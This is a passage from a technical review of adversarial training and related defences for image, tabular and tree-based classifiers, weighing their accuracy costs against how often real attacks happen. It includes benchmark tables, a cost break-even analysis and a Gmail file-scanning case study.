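Whether AR-AT improves both scores depends on the network and dataset. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy was 12.8 points higher than with TRADES, and its robust accuracy was 0.2 points lower. On CIFAR-10 with a much wider network, clean accuracy was 6.6 points higher and robust accuracy 1.0 point lower. Averaging the weights during training raised robust accuracy above that of TRADES, with 90.06% clean and 54.03% robust accuracy, but Pan and Yao's benchmark showed that weight averaging also makes ordinary PGD training more robust. AR-AT can't be applied directly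 to most transformers because they don't use batch normalisation.

### Dummy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the requirement that an image and its altered copy receive the same label. Their method, DUCAT, adds a dummy class for each original class, so a CIFAR-10 network has twenty classes. Training teaches the network to assign ordinary images mainly to the original class and altered ones mainly to the matching dummy class. The deployed system converts a prediction of "dummy cat" back to "cat".

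With PGD training on a ResNet-18, DUCAT appeared to raise clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. These would have been unusually large gains for a method that used no extra data.

Testing with AutoAttack overstated the defence's robust accuracy. AutoAttack tries to push an image out of its true class, but many successful pushes land in that class's dummy twin, which the system converts back to the right answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu and Feng, 2026) attacks both classes at once and reduced robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%.

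DUCAT gains 6 points of clean accuracy but loses 17 points of robust accuracy compared with ordinary PGD training. Lowering β in TRADES probably gives a better trade-off. At β = 0.4, Zhang and colleagues' network had 87.91% clean accuracy and 41.50% accuracy under 20-step PGD, although that is a weaker attack.

### Robust alignment

In *Robust Alignment* (2026), Wang, Ye and colleagues looked for the training images that cause the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. They called an image borderline if an attack with a tenth of the usual budget was enough to fool the network. Weakening the training attack on borderline images hardly changed the network's robustness, and it raised clean accuracy when the attack strength was suitable. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

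The RAAT method therefore uses smaller perturbations for borderline images. It also adds a penalty that makes predictions change gradually as the input changes. During training, the method takes two variants of a photograph, such as two different crops, attacks both and blends the results. The prediction for the blend should match the same blend of the predictions for the two unattacked variants. This aim is similar to that of Wang and Liu, who wanted the scores to change in proportion to the input.

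| Network and dataset | PGD, clean | PGD, AutoAttack | RAAT, clean | RAAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49% | 50.96% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 25.02% | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 46.32% | 17.07% | 46.77% | 17.88% |

RAAT improves both scores in every row, but only slightly. The scores are averages of three runs, which typically varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points, so the WideResNet's gain of 0.05 points in clean accuracy could be due to variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT++, a variant with a different loss, has 3.2 points less clean accuracy than PGD training but 0.8 points more robust accuracy.

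Training on generated images improves accuracy more than refinements like RAAT do. The strongest version of RAAT, which also averages the weights, reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy with PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. Croce and colleagues list a network with the same architecture, trained with 100 million generated images, that reached 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy.

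### Sparse fine-tuning

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet by adversarially training them for CIFAR-10. In one network, ViT-B, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total size of the gradients during adversarial training. Setting those weights to zero in the finished network cut its accuracy against 20-step PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% only reduced it to 39.48%.

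Their method, SAFT, therefore trains only the most important weights, about 5% of those in the network's main layers, and freezes the rest. Freezing might be expected to preserve clean accuracy, since most of the original network stays intact, but it usually had the opposite effect:

| Network | Standard, clean | All weights trained, clean | All weights trained, AutoAttack | SAFT, clean | SAFT, AutoAttack |
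|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 96.26% | 85.04% | 41.16% | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| ViT-S | 94.49% | 83.09% | 40.53% | 78.13% | 38.47% |
| Swin-B | 87.26% | 72.00% | 35.92% | 67.37% | 33.20% |

On ViT-B, SAFT lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by less than half a point. On the other two networks, it lowered both. Combining SAFT with TRADES on ViT-B had the opposite effect, raising clean accuracy from 86.24% to 87.00% and lowering AutoAttack accuracy from 41.38% to 41.04%. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the trade-off.

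The main benefit of SAFT is lower memory use. It cut the memory needed to train ViT-B from 6.6 GiB to 5.6 but did not shorten training. SAFT also did better than LoRA, a common method that saves memory by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. With LoRA, the same network reached only 79.51% clean and 38.63% robust accuracy. An engineer whose hardware can train all the weights has little reason to use either method.

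## How do these defences fare on tabular data?

Adversarial training protects some tabular classifiers while lowering clean accuracy by a percentage point or two, and robust versions of decision-tree ensembles have lost even less. But the published results are harder to interpret than those for images, because many of the attacks produce records that could not exist, and some reported gains come only from the model flagging more or fewer cases than before.

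### Small changes that cannot happen

A real applicant can change only some parts of a loan application. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers and sorts the limits on an altered record into three kinds: fields that must stay fixed, the permitted type and range of each field, and links between fields.

An attack designed for images ignores all of this. Suppose a bank standardises its loan records, and an attacker moves every field of one record by a tenth of a standard deviation:

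| Field | True value | Altered value | Could it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $60,000 | $62,000 | Yes, if the bank does not check |
| Yearly debt payments | $18,000 | $17,400 | Yes, if the bank does not check |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 30% | 29% | No: $17,400 / $62,000 is 28.1% |
| Late payments on file | 1 | 0.9 | No: it must be a whole number, and the applicant cannot edit it |
| Rents home (0 or 1) | 1 | 0.95 | No |
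| Owns home (0 or 1) | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| Age | 41 | 42.2 | No |

The change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of only 0.26, but no applicant could submit this record. The applicant could instead overstate his income by $2,000 and leave the rest alone. The bank would then calculate a ratio of $18,000 / $62,000, or 29.0%, so one false statement changes two fields. He may not know about the second field. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *Tabular Bench* that lenders often compute extra features internally and keep the formulas secret.

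A perturbation with a small norm can also change the right answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field has changed, but the applicant is now a worse risk, so a model is right to reject him. Likewise, someone who really pays off a credit card becomes a better risk, and approving him is not a mistake.

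### Testing with and without the rules

An attack can respect the rules by leaving fixed fields alone, rounding the others to permitted values and recalculating linked fields. TabularBench, a benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, combines two attacks. One is a version of PGD that rewards errors and penalises broken rules. The other is a genetic search for records that fool the model, stay close to the original and break no rules.

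Testers can badly overrate a model if they don't use an attack that respects the rules for valid records. On unaltered data, one of the benchmark's credit models caught 69.5% of the loans that borrowers failed to repay. An attack that ignored the rules left this figure at 69.5%, because the benchmark counts an invalid record as a failed attack. An attack that respected the rules cut it to 7.9%. For one botnet detector, the figure was 96% under the first attack and 0% under the second.

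A test that counts invalid records as successful attacks can be just as uninformative. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, attacked a network-intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The detector classified 99.3% of 1,000 unaltered records correctly. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, lowered this to 18.8%, but partly by writing numbers as large as 247,739 into fields that can only be 0 or 1. After a repair step made the altered records valid again, accuracy was 57.3%.

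The most damaging attack in the test was A2PM, which was designed for tables. It lowered accuracy to 11.3% in less than a fifth of a second while keeping the records valid, but only in the sense that they had the right format. A2PM could change the network protocol and the connection state, and Silva and colleagues did not check whether the altered traffic could still carry out an intrusion.

Poorly chosen attack settings can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested a small neural network that classifies network traffic, and averaged its accuracy over attack budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The average was 71.3% under FGSM but 76.1% under ten-step PGD. A one-step attack that beats a many-step attack is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, and here the cause was PGD's small step size. Ten steps of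 0.01 could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. With steps of 0.1, PGD lowered the average to 67.4%.

### What TabularBench measures

TabularBench covers five datasets (credit scoring, botnet traffic, phishing addresses, malware, and the survival of intensive-care patients) and five neural networks designed for tables. Its main results give each network's clean and robust accuracy after standard training and after adversarial training. For one credit model, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3% and clean accuracy from 69.5% to 73.9%. But it lowered clean accuracy from 66.4% to 15.6% for another credit model, and from 96.0% to 0.2% for a botnet detector.

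None of these figures is accuracy in the usual sense. According to the benchmark's appendix, the attacks start only from correctly classified examples of the critical class: bad loans, botnets, phishing addresses, malware, and patients who died. The "clean accuracy" closely matches the recall listed elsewhere in the appendix, which is the share of those critical cases that the model catches. It leaves out every mistake on good borrowers and harmless traffic. The appendix also lists accuracy over all cases, and the two measures often move in opposite directions. Each cell below shows the change from standard to adversarial training:

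| Task and network | Critical cases caught | Caught under attack | Accuracy over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 63.3% → 59.0% |
| Credit, RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 64.1% → 62.8% |
| Credit, STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 64.6% → 78.8% |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 99.9% → 99.3% |
| Phishing, VIME | 92.5% → 93.4% | 49.5% → 69.8% | 92.8% → 92.5% |
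| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4% → 99.5% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 94.6% → 70.0% |
| Intensive care, RLN | 77.5% → 78.0% | 60.9% → 66.6% | 79.6% → 78.9% |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.8% → 98.4% | 5.3% → 58.4% | 77.7% → 10.4% |

The first credit model became far harder to attack, but it also rejected more people, which is partly why it caught more bad loans. Judging by its precision and recall, it turned away about 45% of the borrowers who would have repaid, up from 38%.

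The credit model that collapsed, by contrast, began approving almost everyone. Its overall accuracy rose by 14 points because four out of five borrowers in the data repaid their loans. TabNet with adversarial training approved every applicant, a policy that is right 79.9% of the time on this dataset. The botnet detector's 99.3% accuracy is equally uninformative, because its figures imply that it flagged only two connections in the whole test set, one of them correctly, and missed the other 406 botnet connections.

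TabNet's apparent gains on the phishing and intensive-care data come from flagging too many cases. After adversarial training, it flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses as phishing, up from about 5%, and predicted death for nearly every intensive-care patient. An attacker has little chance of passing off a phishing address as harmless to a model that flags most legitimate ones, so the model's robust accuracy looks excellent. In the benchmark's extreme case, TabNet trained adversarially with one kind of synthetic data rejected every loan applicant and scored 100% with and without an attack.

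### Why some of the models collapsed

Simonetto and colleagues do not explain these failures. They investigated a different collapse, which happened when they added synthetic credit records from a particular generator, but found nothing in the records that explained it.

A badly placed cut-off is a likely cause. A classifier of this kind gives each case a score and flags the case if the score exceeds a cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen critical case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so it does not depend on the cut-off. The botnet detector's AUC fell only from 0.996 to 0.978, so it still ranked most botnets above most harmless traffic, although it flagged almost no botnets. Simonetto and colleagues tuned all their models for AUC, which does not change if every score shifts by the same amount, so the tuning would not have prevented the scores from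 drifting to one side of the cut-off.

If that is the cause, an engineer could recover much of the detector's usefulness by choosing a new cut-off on held-out data. They would have to measure robustness again, because the new cut-off also changes how far an attacker has to move a score. The collapsed credit model also lost some of its ability to rank borrowers, with AUC falling from 0.709 to 0.679.

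All the collapses without synthetic data involved TabNet or STG. Both networks have a component that learns which features to use, but the benchmark doesn't test whether this component causes the collapses. On the four datasets with full figures, adversarial training never lowered the other three networks' overall accuracy by more than 4.3 points, and the loss was usually about one point or less. On the malware data, every network was robust without a defence.

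Synthetic training records sometimes helped where adversarial training alone did not. After adversarial training, for instance, the VIME network identified 65.5% of bad loans on clean data but only 10.4% under attack. Simonetto and colleagues added records made with a form of CutMix, which fills half the fields of one record with values from another record of the same class. With these records, the network identified 57.0% of bad loans on clean data and 52.9% under attack, and its overall accuracy rose from 65.1% to 68.2%. No method of making synthetic records was best for every network and task.

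Simonetto and colleagues also report that clean and robust results are correlated after adversarial training. On the credit data, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.76. Part of this may be due to the cut-off for flagging a case. Both results count only critical cases, so a model that flags more cases of every kind will do better on both.

### Adversarial training on Lending Club loans

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) report both overall accuracy and recall for each class, which makes their results easier to judge. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. Their gradient attacks could change only four numbers: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, and the share of available revolving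 credit in use. One fifth of each defended model's training records were adversarial, and the rest were clean.

They tested the models with FGSM and PGD at a budget of 0.1, with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and with random noise that sets some fields to their minimum or maximum. The neural network's results were:

| Training | Test data | Accuracy | Defaults caught | Good loans approved |
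|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 81.5% | 77.3% | 82.5% |
| Standard | FGSM | 80.0% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| Standard | DeepFool | 81.0% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Standard | Random noise | 78.6% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| FGSM | Clean | 84.8% | 68.4% | 88.8% |
| FGSM | FGSM | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| FGSM | DeepFool | 83.7% | 62.9% | 88.8% |
| FGSM | Random noise | 81.8% | 66.5% | 85.6% |

FGSM training raised the neural network's clean accuracy, the usual measure of a defence's side effects, by 3.3 points, but lowered the share of defaults it caught from 77.3% to 68.4%. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, the network approved roughly 3,200 more good borrowers and 1,100 more who went on to default. Its AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.897, so it became more lenient without getting better at telling the two groups apart. The transformer changed in the same way: its accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, and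 the share of defaults it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. A second set of runs on the neural network gave a smaller change in the same direction.

### Models that improve under attack

The FGSM-trained network caught 84.7% of defaults when borrowers falsified their records but only 68.4% when they told the truth, which is an undesirable result for a defence.

The last column of the table suggests what went wrong. The share of good loans approved is the same on clean data and under FGSM, DeepFool and PGD. If the attacks had altered the good borrowers' records, at least a few decisions would almost certainly have changed. The attacks aimed for the label "fully paid", and Niewzwaag and colleagues describe them as pushing defaulters towards it, so they seem to have altered only the defaulters' records. Every altered record in training would then have belonged to a defaulter, and the network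 could learn to treat the alteration itself as a sign of default. This is a form of label leaking, the failure that Kurakin and colleagues found in images.

FGSM's changes are especially easy to see, because it changes a field either by the full budget or not at all. Niewzwaag and colleagues scaled each field to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of the field's whole range. The median borrower earned $64,000, but the highest income in the raw data was $8.7 million. They removed implausible values before scaling, but even if this had reduced the highest income to $640,000, the attack would still have doubled the median borrower's income.

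Niewzwaag and colleagues explain the FGSM and PGD results in much the same way, saying that the attack shifts records by a fixed amount and the model learns to recognise the shift. The DeepFool results support this explanation. DeepFool makes small changes that differ from record to record, and against it the FGSM-trained network caught only 62.9% of defaults, while the undefended network caught 75.1%.

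In real lending, the trick would fail in another way. Some applicants who will repay also exaggerate their income to get approved, and a network that treats exaggeration as proof of default would reject them. An engineer can avoid this by altering the records of both good and bad borrowers, in training and in testing, so that the alteration no longer reveals the label.

Training on DeepFool examples produced a more believable defence. The network caught 78.7% of defaults on clean data, 76.1% under FGSM and 78.4% under DeepFool, so attacks made it slightly worse, as expected. Its accuracy on clean data was 80.6%, a drop of 0.9 points. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of all the attacks, but the transformer trained this way shows the same suspicious improvement under attack as with FGSM training, catching 75.0% of defaults on clean data and 95.4% under FGSM.

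The undefended models also look safer here than they do in TabularBench. Under FGSM, the share of defaults the neural network caught fell by only 7.5 points, whereas the strongest attack on TabularBench's credit models, which use data from the same lender, often left almost nothing. Fewer changeable fields and weaker attacks explain part of the difference, and the data may explain some of it too. The Lending Club models reached an AUC of about 0.90, against about 0.72 in TabularBench, and Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of this dataset contain information that reveals the outcome. If the version used here does, and the attacker cannot change the revealing fields, the models would seem more robust than a real lender's could be.

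### Why gradient attacks fail on decision trees

Many organisations classify tabular data with ensembles of decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds $40,000, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a fixed prediction. A random forest averages many trees trained separately. XGBoost and CatBoost use boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

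In a decision tree, a small change to a feature such as income usually leaves a record in the same leaf, and the output doesn't change. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. This resembles gradient masking. The model can still be fooled, because a record just below a cut-off needs only a small increase to move to a different leaf.

Rajhans and Khawarev show that an unsuitable attack can make a model look robust when it isn't. They tested an XGBoost model that detects phishing addresses with 98.1% clean accuracy. ZOO, which estimates the gradient by making tiny changes to the input and observing the output, only reduced average accuracy across the attack budgets to 98.0%, and giving it ten times as many steps made no difference. Square Attack, the random search included in AutoAttack, reduced the average to 36.2%. ZOO had some effect on a random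 forest, whose output changes more gradually because it averages many trees, but Square Attack was again stronger, with accuracy at 79.3% compared with 91.5% under ZOO.

The same attack can supply training data. Rajhans and Khawarev added altered copies equal to a quarter of the training set and retrained the models:

| Data and model | Average accuracy under Square Attack | Change in clean accuracy |
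|---|---|---|
| Phishing, XGBoost | 37.2% → 75.5% | −0.1 points |
| Phishing, random forest | 76.9% → 72.0% | −0.4 points |
| Network traffic, random forest | 18.4% → 34.0% | −0.7 points |

The phishing results are weak evidence about real attackers. Each feature in the dataset, such as whether an address contains a certain symbol, takes only two or three values, and the attack could move each one by at most 0.3 standard deviations. Such a shift will normally produce a value in between, which no web address can have. Retraining may have taught XGBoost to handle impossible records. The comparison between ZOO and Square Attack is still useful, because both attacks were allowed the same changes.

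### Robust splitting and boosting

Engineers can also make a tree more robust by changing how its questions are chosen. Ordinary training tries many questions and picks the one that best separates the classes, while robust splitting picks the one that separates them best after the attacker has moved examples across the cut-off.

Suppose ten of twenty card payments are fraudulent. Splitting them by whether the amount exceeds €100.50 separates the frauds from the honest payments perfectly, but six of the frauds are for exactly €100. Splitting them by whether the account is more than 30 days old puts two payments in the wrong group, but no payment is close to that cut-off. Ordinary training chooses the amount because it gives no errors rather than two. A fraudster who can change the amount by €1 and the account's apparent age by a day can move six frauds to the honest side of the amount split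 and none across the age split. Robust splitting counts those six as errors, so it chooses the account's age, which still gives only two.

Robust boosting applies the same idea to the loss. It trains each new tree to correct the examples that the ensemble already gets wrong and those that an attacker could turn into errors.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared several of these methods. Groot is a random forest with robust splitting, and Robust Boost is a robust form of boosting. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, as medians of seven runs:

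| Dataset | Random forest | Groot | Ordinary boosting | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 77% / 10% | 77% / 76% | 76% / 3% | 78% / 78% |
| Malware | 58% / 41% | 59% / 58% | 56% / 45% | 60% / 60% |
| German credit | 73% / 70% | 70% / 69% | 69% / 66% | 73% / 72% |
| Income survey | 85% / 84% | 85% / 84% | 81% / 81% | 85% / 85% |

Groot lost three points of clean accuracy on the German credit data and none on the other datasets. Robust Boost was at least as accurate as ordinary boosting on all four. The robustness of tree ensembles can also be tested exactly. Gerlach and colleagues used an optimisation program that either finds a successful attack within the budget or proves that none exists, so these robust accuracies are exact, whereas those from AutoAttack are upper bounds.

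The defences lost little accuracy because the budgets were very small. Gerlach and colleagues chose each budget so that attacks within it would fool an ordinary forest on about a tenth of the cases the forest normally gets right. For payment fraud, the resulting ℓ∞ budget was 0.00015 in the units of the prepared data. Robustness to very small changes should reduce accuracy only slightly, as Kumano's formula for normally distributed classes showed. A larger budget might reduce accuracy much more.

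In the payment-fraud result, the budget was meant to fool the ordinary forest on a tenth of those cases, but it fooled it on 87% of them. The forest used to set the budget must have been much more robust than the one in the final comparison. The drop from 77% to 10% may therefore exaggerate how fragile a typical forest is, though Groot's 76% doesn't depend on that comparison.

Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the most common class, and they suspect that ordinary boosting sometimes did this on the fraud data. Their table gives only accuracy, so readers can't rule this out for the other methods. They also let the attacker change every field, each independently of the others. An engineer who adopts Groot or Robust Boost should measure recall for each class and repeat the test with an attack that respects the constraints on their own data.

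Groot's short training time is a practical reason to start with it. On the fraud data, Groot trained in 2.5 seconds, while Robust Boost took 47 minutes. The exact test is slower for forests, and checking a Groot forest took 10 to 100 times as long as training it. That time grows steeply with tree depth.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is trained in advance on a very large number of datasets. To classify new loan applications, an engineer inputs them with a table of past loans and their outcomes, and the model predicts the new outcomes without further training. Scaling the features works as before, but adversarial training and weight penalties are not part of the usual procedure because the engineer never updates the weights.

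An engineer could defend a tabular foundation model by fine-tuning it on adversarial examples, or by adding altered records with their correct labels to the table of past loans. Some theory supports hardening the model before use. Kumano proved that a simplified transformer, adversarially trained in advance, can classify new datasets with optimal robustness from the examples in its input, provided that the classes follow normal distributions, which they rarely do in real tables. None of the experiments on tabular data described here included a foundation model, so they don't show how much accuracy such a model would lose if defended this way.

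## When does the accuracy cost make a model unusable?

A hardened model is not worth using if its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs do more harm than the attacks it stops would have done. It can also be unusable regardless of how many attacks there are, for instance if it misses too many cases of a rare disease. Documented attacks with adversarial examples are so rare that losing ten percentage points of accuracy is hard to justify unless a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary error.

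### The break-even point

Bunzel considers a loss of two points of accuracy tolerable and a loss of ten possibly ruinous, but the limit depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Suppose a share π of all inputs comes from attackers and the rest are honest. Let c be the average harm from an ordinary error, a wrong answer on an honest input, and k the average harm from a successful attack. The accuracy cost is the clean accuracy hardening loses, and the gain is the robust accuracy it adds.

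Hardening adds c × accuracy cost to the average cost of an honest input, and takes k × gain off the average cost of an attacked one. It therefore pays when

π / (1 − π) > (c × accuracy cost) / (k × gain in robust accuracy).

The left side is the number of attacked inputs for every honest one.

Waseda and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 lost 11.72 points of clean accuracy and gained 50.04 points of robust accuracy. If an ordinary error and a successful attack cost the same, the right side is 11.72 / 50.04 = 0.234, so π has to exceed 0.234 / 1.234, or 19%. The threshold falls as attacks become more costly:

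| Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary error | Share of inputs that must be attacks | Attacks per million honest inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 234,200 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 23,420 |
| 100 | 0.23% | 2,342 |
| 1,000 | 0.023% | 234 |

On a million clean inputs, a drop of 11.72 percentage points in accuracy means 117,200 extra errors. If a successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, hardening has to stop 1,172 attacks to make up for them. It stops only about half of attacks, so the model would have to face 2,342 for hardening to break even.

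The choice of ResNet-18 figures does not change the result much. Wang and colleagues measured 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack for a hardened ResNet-18, and Bunzel gives 93.02% clean accuracy for the standard model. With these figures, the equal-cost threshold is 18% if the standard model has no robust accuracy. Using a better hardened model changes the threshold more. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer is 3.74 points less accurate than the best standard CIFAR-10 model and has 74.97% robust accuracy, which lowers the threshold to about 5%.

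### Which attacks count

The gain in robust accuracy applies only to attacks like those in the test. If three-quarters of attackers use another method that fools both models equally often, the average gain over all attacks is a quarter as large, and the threshold at a cost ratio of 100 rises from 0.23% to about 0.9%.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that a real attacker can often try again from a different starting point. The usual test gives him one image and a small budget. The hardened ResNet-18 resists about half of all attacks, so if attempts succeed independently, an attacker with five different images gets at least one through 97% of the time. Hardening then stops only 3% of attackers. At a cost ratio of 100, it is justified only if there are at least about 37,000 attackers per million honest inputs,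 instead of 2,342.

An operator who limits repeated attempts, or whose attackers have only one chance, gets much more out of the same hardened model.

### When average accuracy misleads

The rule uses one average cost for all ordinary errors. That works for sorting holiday photographs, but a bank loses far more on a default than on turning away a good customer. The FGSM-trained credit network described earlier was more accurate than the undefended one, but it approved about 1,100 more defaulters and 3,200 more good borrowers. If a default costs the lender more than about three times what a good loan earns, switching to the defended network loses money even without any attacks.

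Hardening can also shift errors the other way. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), hardened detectors had about the same accuracy as the standard one but tended to flag more harmless files and miss less malware. An engineer can allow for this by replacing c × accuracy cost with two terms, one for extra false alarms and one for extra misses, each multiplied by its own cost. One term may be negative.

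Rare classes barely affect average accuracy, so the botnet detector described earlier kept 99.3% accuracy while missing almost every botnet connection. Likewise, an overall loss of two points could be a loss of 40 points for a group that makes up 5% of users. The engineer therefore has to compare the two models' accuracy for each class and each group.

Some uses also require a minimum accuracy. If a contract demands 90% on ordinary inputs, the standard ResNet-18 qualifies at 94.17% and the hardened one fails at 82.45%, whatever the attack rate. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy and protection against attack, but it doesn't give a number for either. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that legislators have postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

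A hardened model that is better than the standard one may still be worse than a third option. Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks, an ordinary error costs $1 and a successful attack costs $100. The average cost per input is then $1.06 with the standard ResNet-18 and $0.67 with the hardened one. If people can do the same job with 90% accuracy, with or without an attack, their mistakes cost $0.20 per input, so they are the better choice if their work costs less than $0.47 per input. A simpler model that was worse than the standard one may also be better than the hardened one.

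### File scanning in Gmail

Google had to weigh these costs for Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) that changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika 90% of the time. In a proof of concept, they got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account.

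Nasr and colleagues then tried adversarial training. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered Magika's accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. The first drop triples the number of errors, adding 20,000 per million files, and the second multiplies it by more than ten, adding over 90,000. Gmail has other checks, so not every misidentified file is a missed virus, but the researchers note that at Gmail's scale even a small drop in accuracy affects millions of users.

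The gain in robust accuracy was also doubtful, because attacks succeeded almost every time once an attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for. A malware author has little reason to stop at 10 or 15 bytes, since nobody checks whether the file has changed and it does the same damage afterwards. Against such an attacker the gain is close to zero, so it can't justify the loss in clean accuracy, however common attacks are.

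Google instead deployed a defence that Nasr and colleagues had designed to resist attackers who do not know the production model's parameters. An attacker with large resources needed to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

### How often attackers use adversarial examples

Nobody has published a reliable value of π for adversarial examples. The available evidence suggests it is very low in most applications, because attackers usually have easier methods.

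*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports finding no incident in the AI Incident Database that involved adversarial examples or gradients. The researchers also obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector, which was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these samples were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found decades-old evasion techniques.

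This is useful evidence about what phishers do, but it covers only pages that made the detector uncertain. A successful adversarial example can make a classifier confidently wrong, and the sample would not have included such a page.

Attackers can also use expertise instead of gradients. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field and needed 320 and 608 queries, respectively.

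A survey of industry practitioners also found little evidence of deliberate attacks using misleading inputs. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners, of whom 17.3% said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. When asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of these involved tampering with training data or labels, and three involved misleading inputs. Of those three, two concerned recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were intentional. In the one clear case of deliberately misleading inputs, job applicants had adjusted their submissions to suit the system, probably without using gradients.

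Among 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach, more than 20% reported a breach of their AI models or applications (IBM, 2026), up from 13% in the previous year's study (IBM, 2025). Because the 2026 study included only organisations that had been breached, its figure does not apply to companies in general. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Hardening a classifier would not have prevented either of these. According to Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025), the 2025 study found that attacks which manipulate a model's input are rare but can have a very high impact.

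Researchers still describe the threat in similar terms. Pustozerova and colleagues write that criminals overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers, and have not yet made large-scale use of attacks optimised against a model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network-intrusion detection. Both papers rely on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for these claims, so they do not independently confirm that little has changed since 2023.

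None of these studies measures the number of attacks per honest input, which the break-even rule requires. Their figures are counts of companies, from a survey, and of incidents, from a database. The ratio could be estimated only from an operator's own records.

### What companies do about it

Few companies test their models against adversarial examples, let alone harden them. In interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. According to Security Management, four out of five organisations in IBM's study were assessing the risk of evasion attacks by 2025, but more than three-quarters did no adversarial testing.

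Apruzzese and colleagues say practitioners give these defences low priority because they see attackers use simple tactics. Grosse and colleagues found some support for this. Companies had more safeguards of any kind, including documentation and plans for incidents, if they had already experienced a circumvention, expected to become a target or had used machine learning for longer. Company size made no significant difference.

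Many companies also have security problems to fix first. Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Access controls do not lower a classifier's accuracy, so a company without them should probably start there.

### The case for hardening anyway

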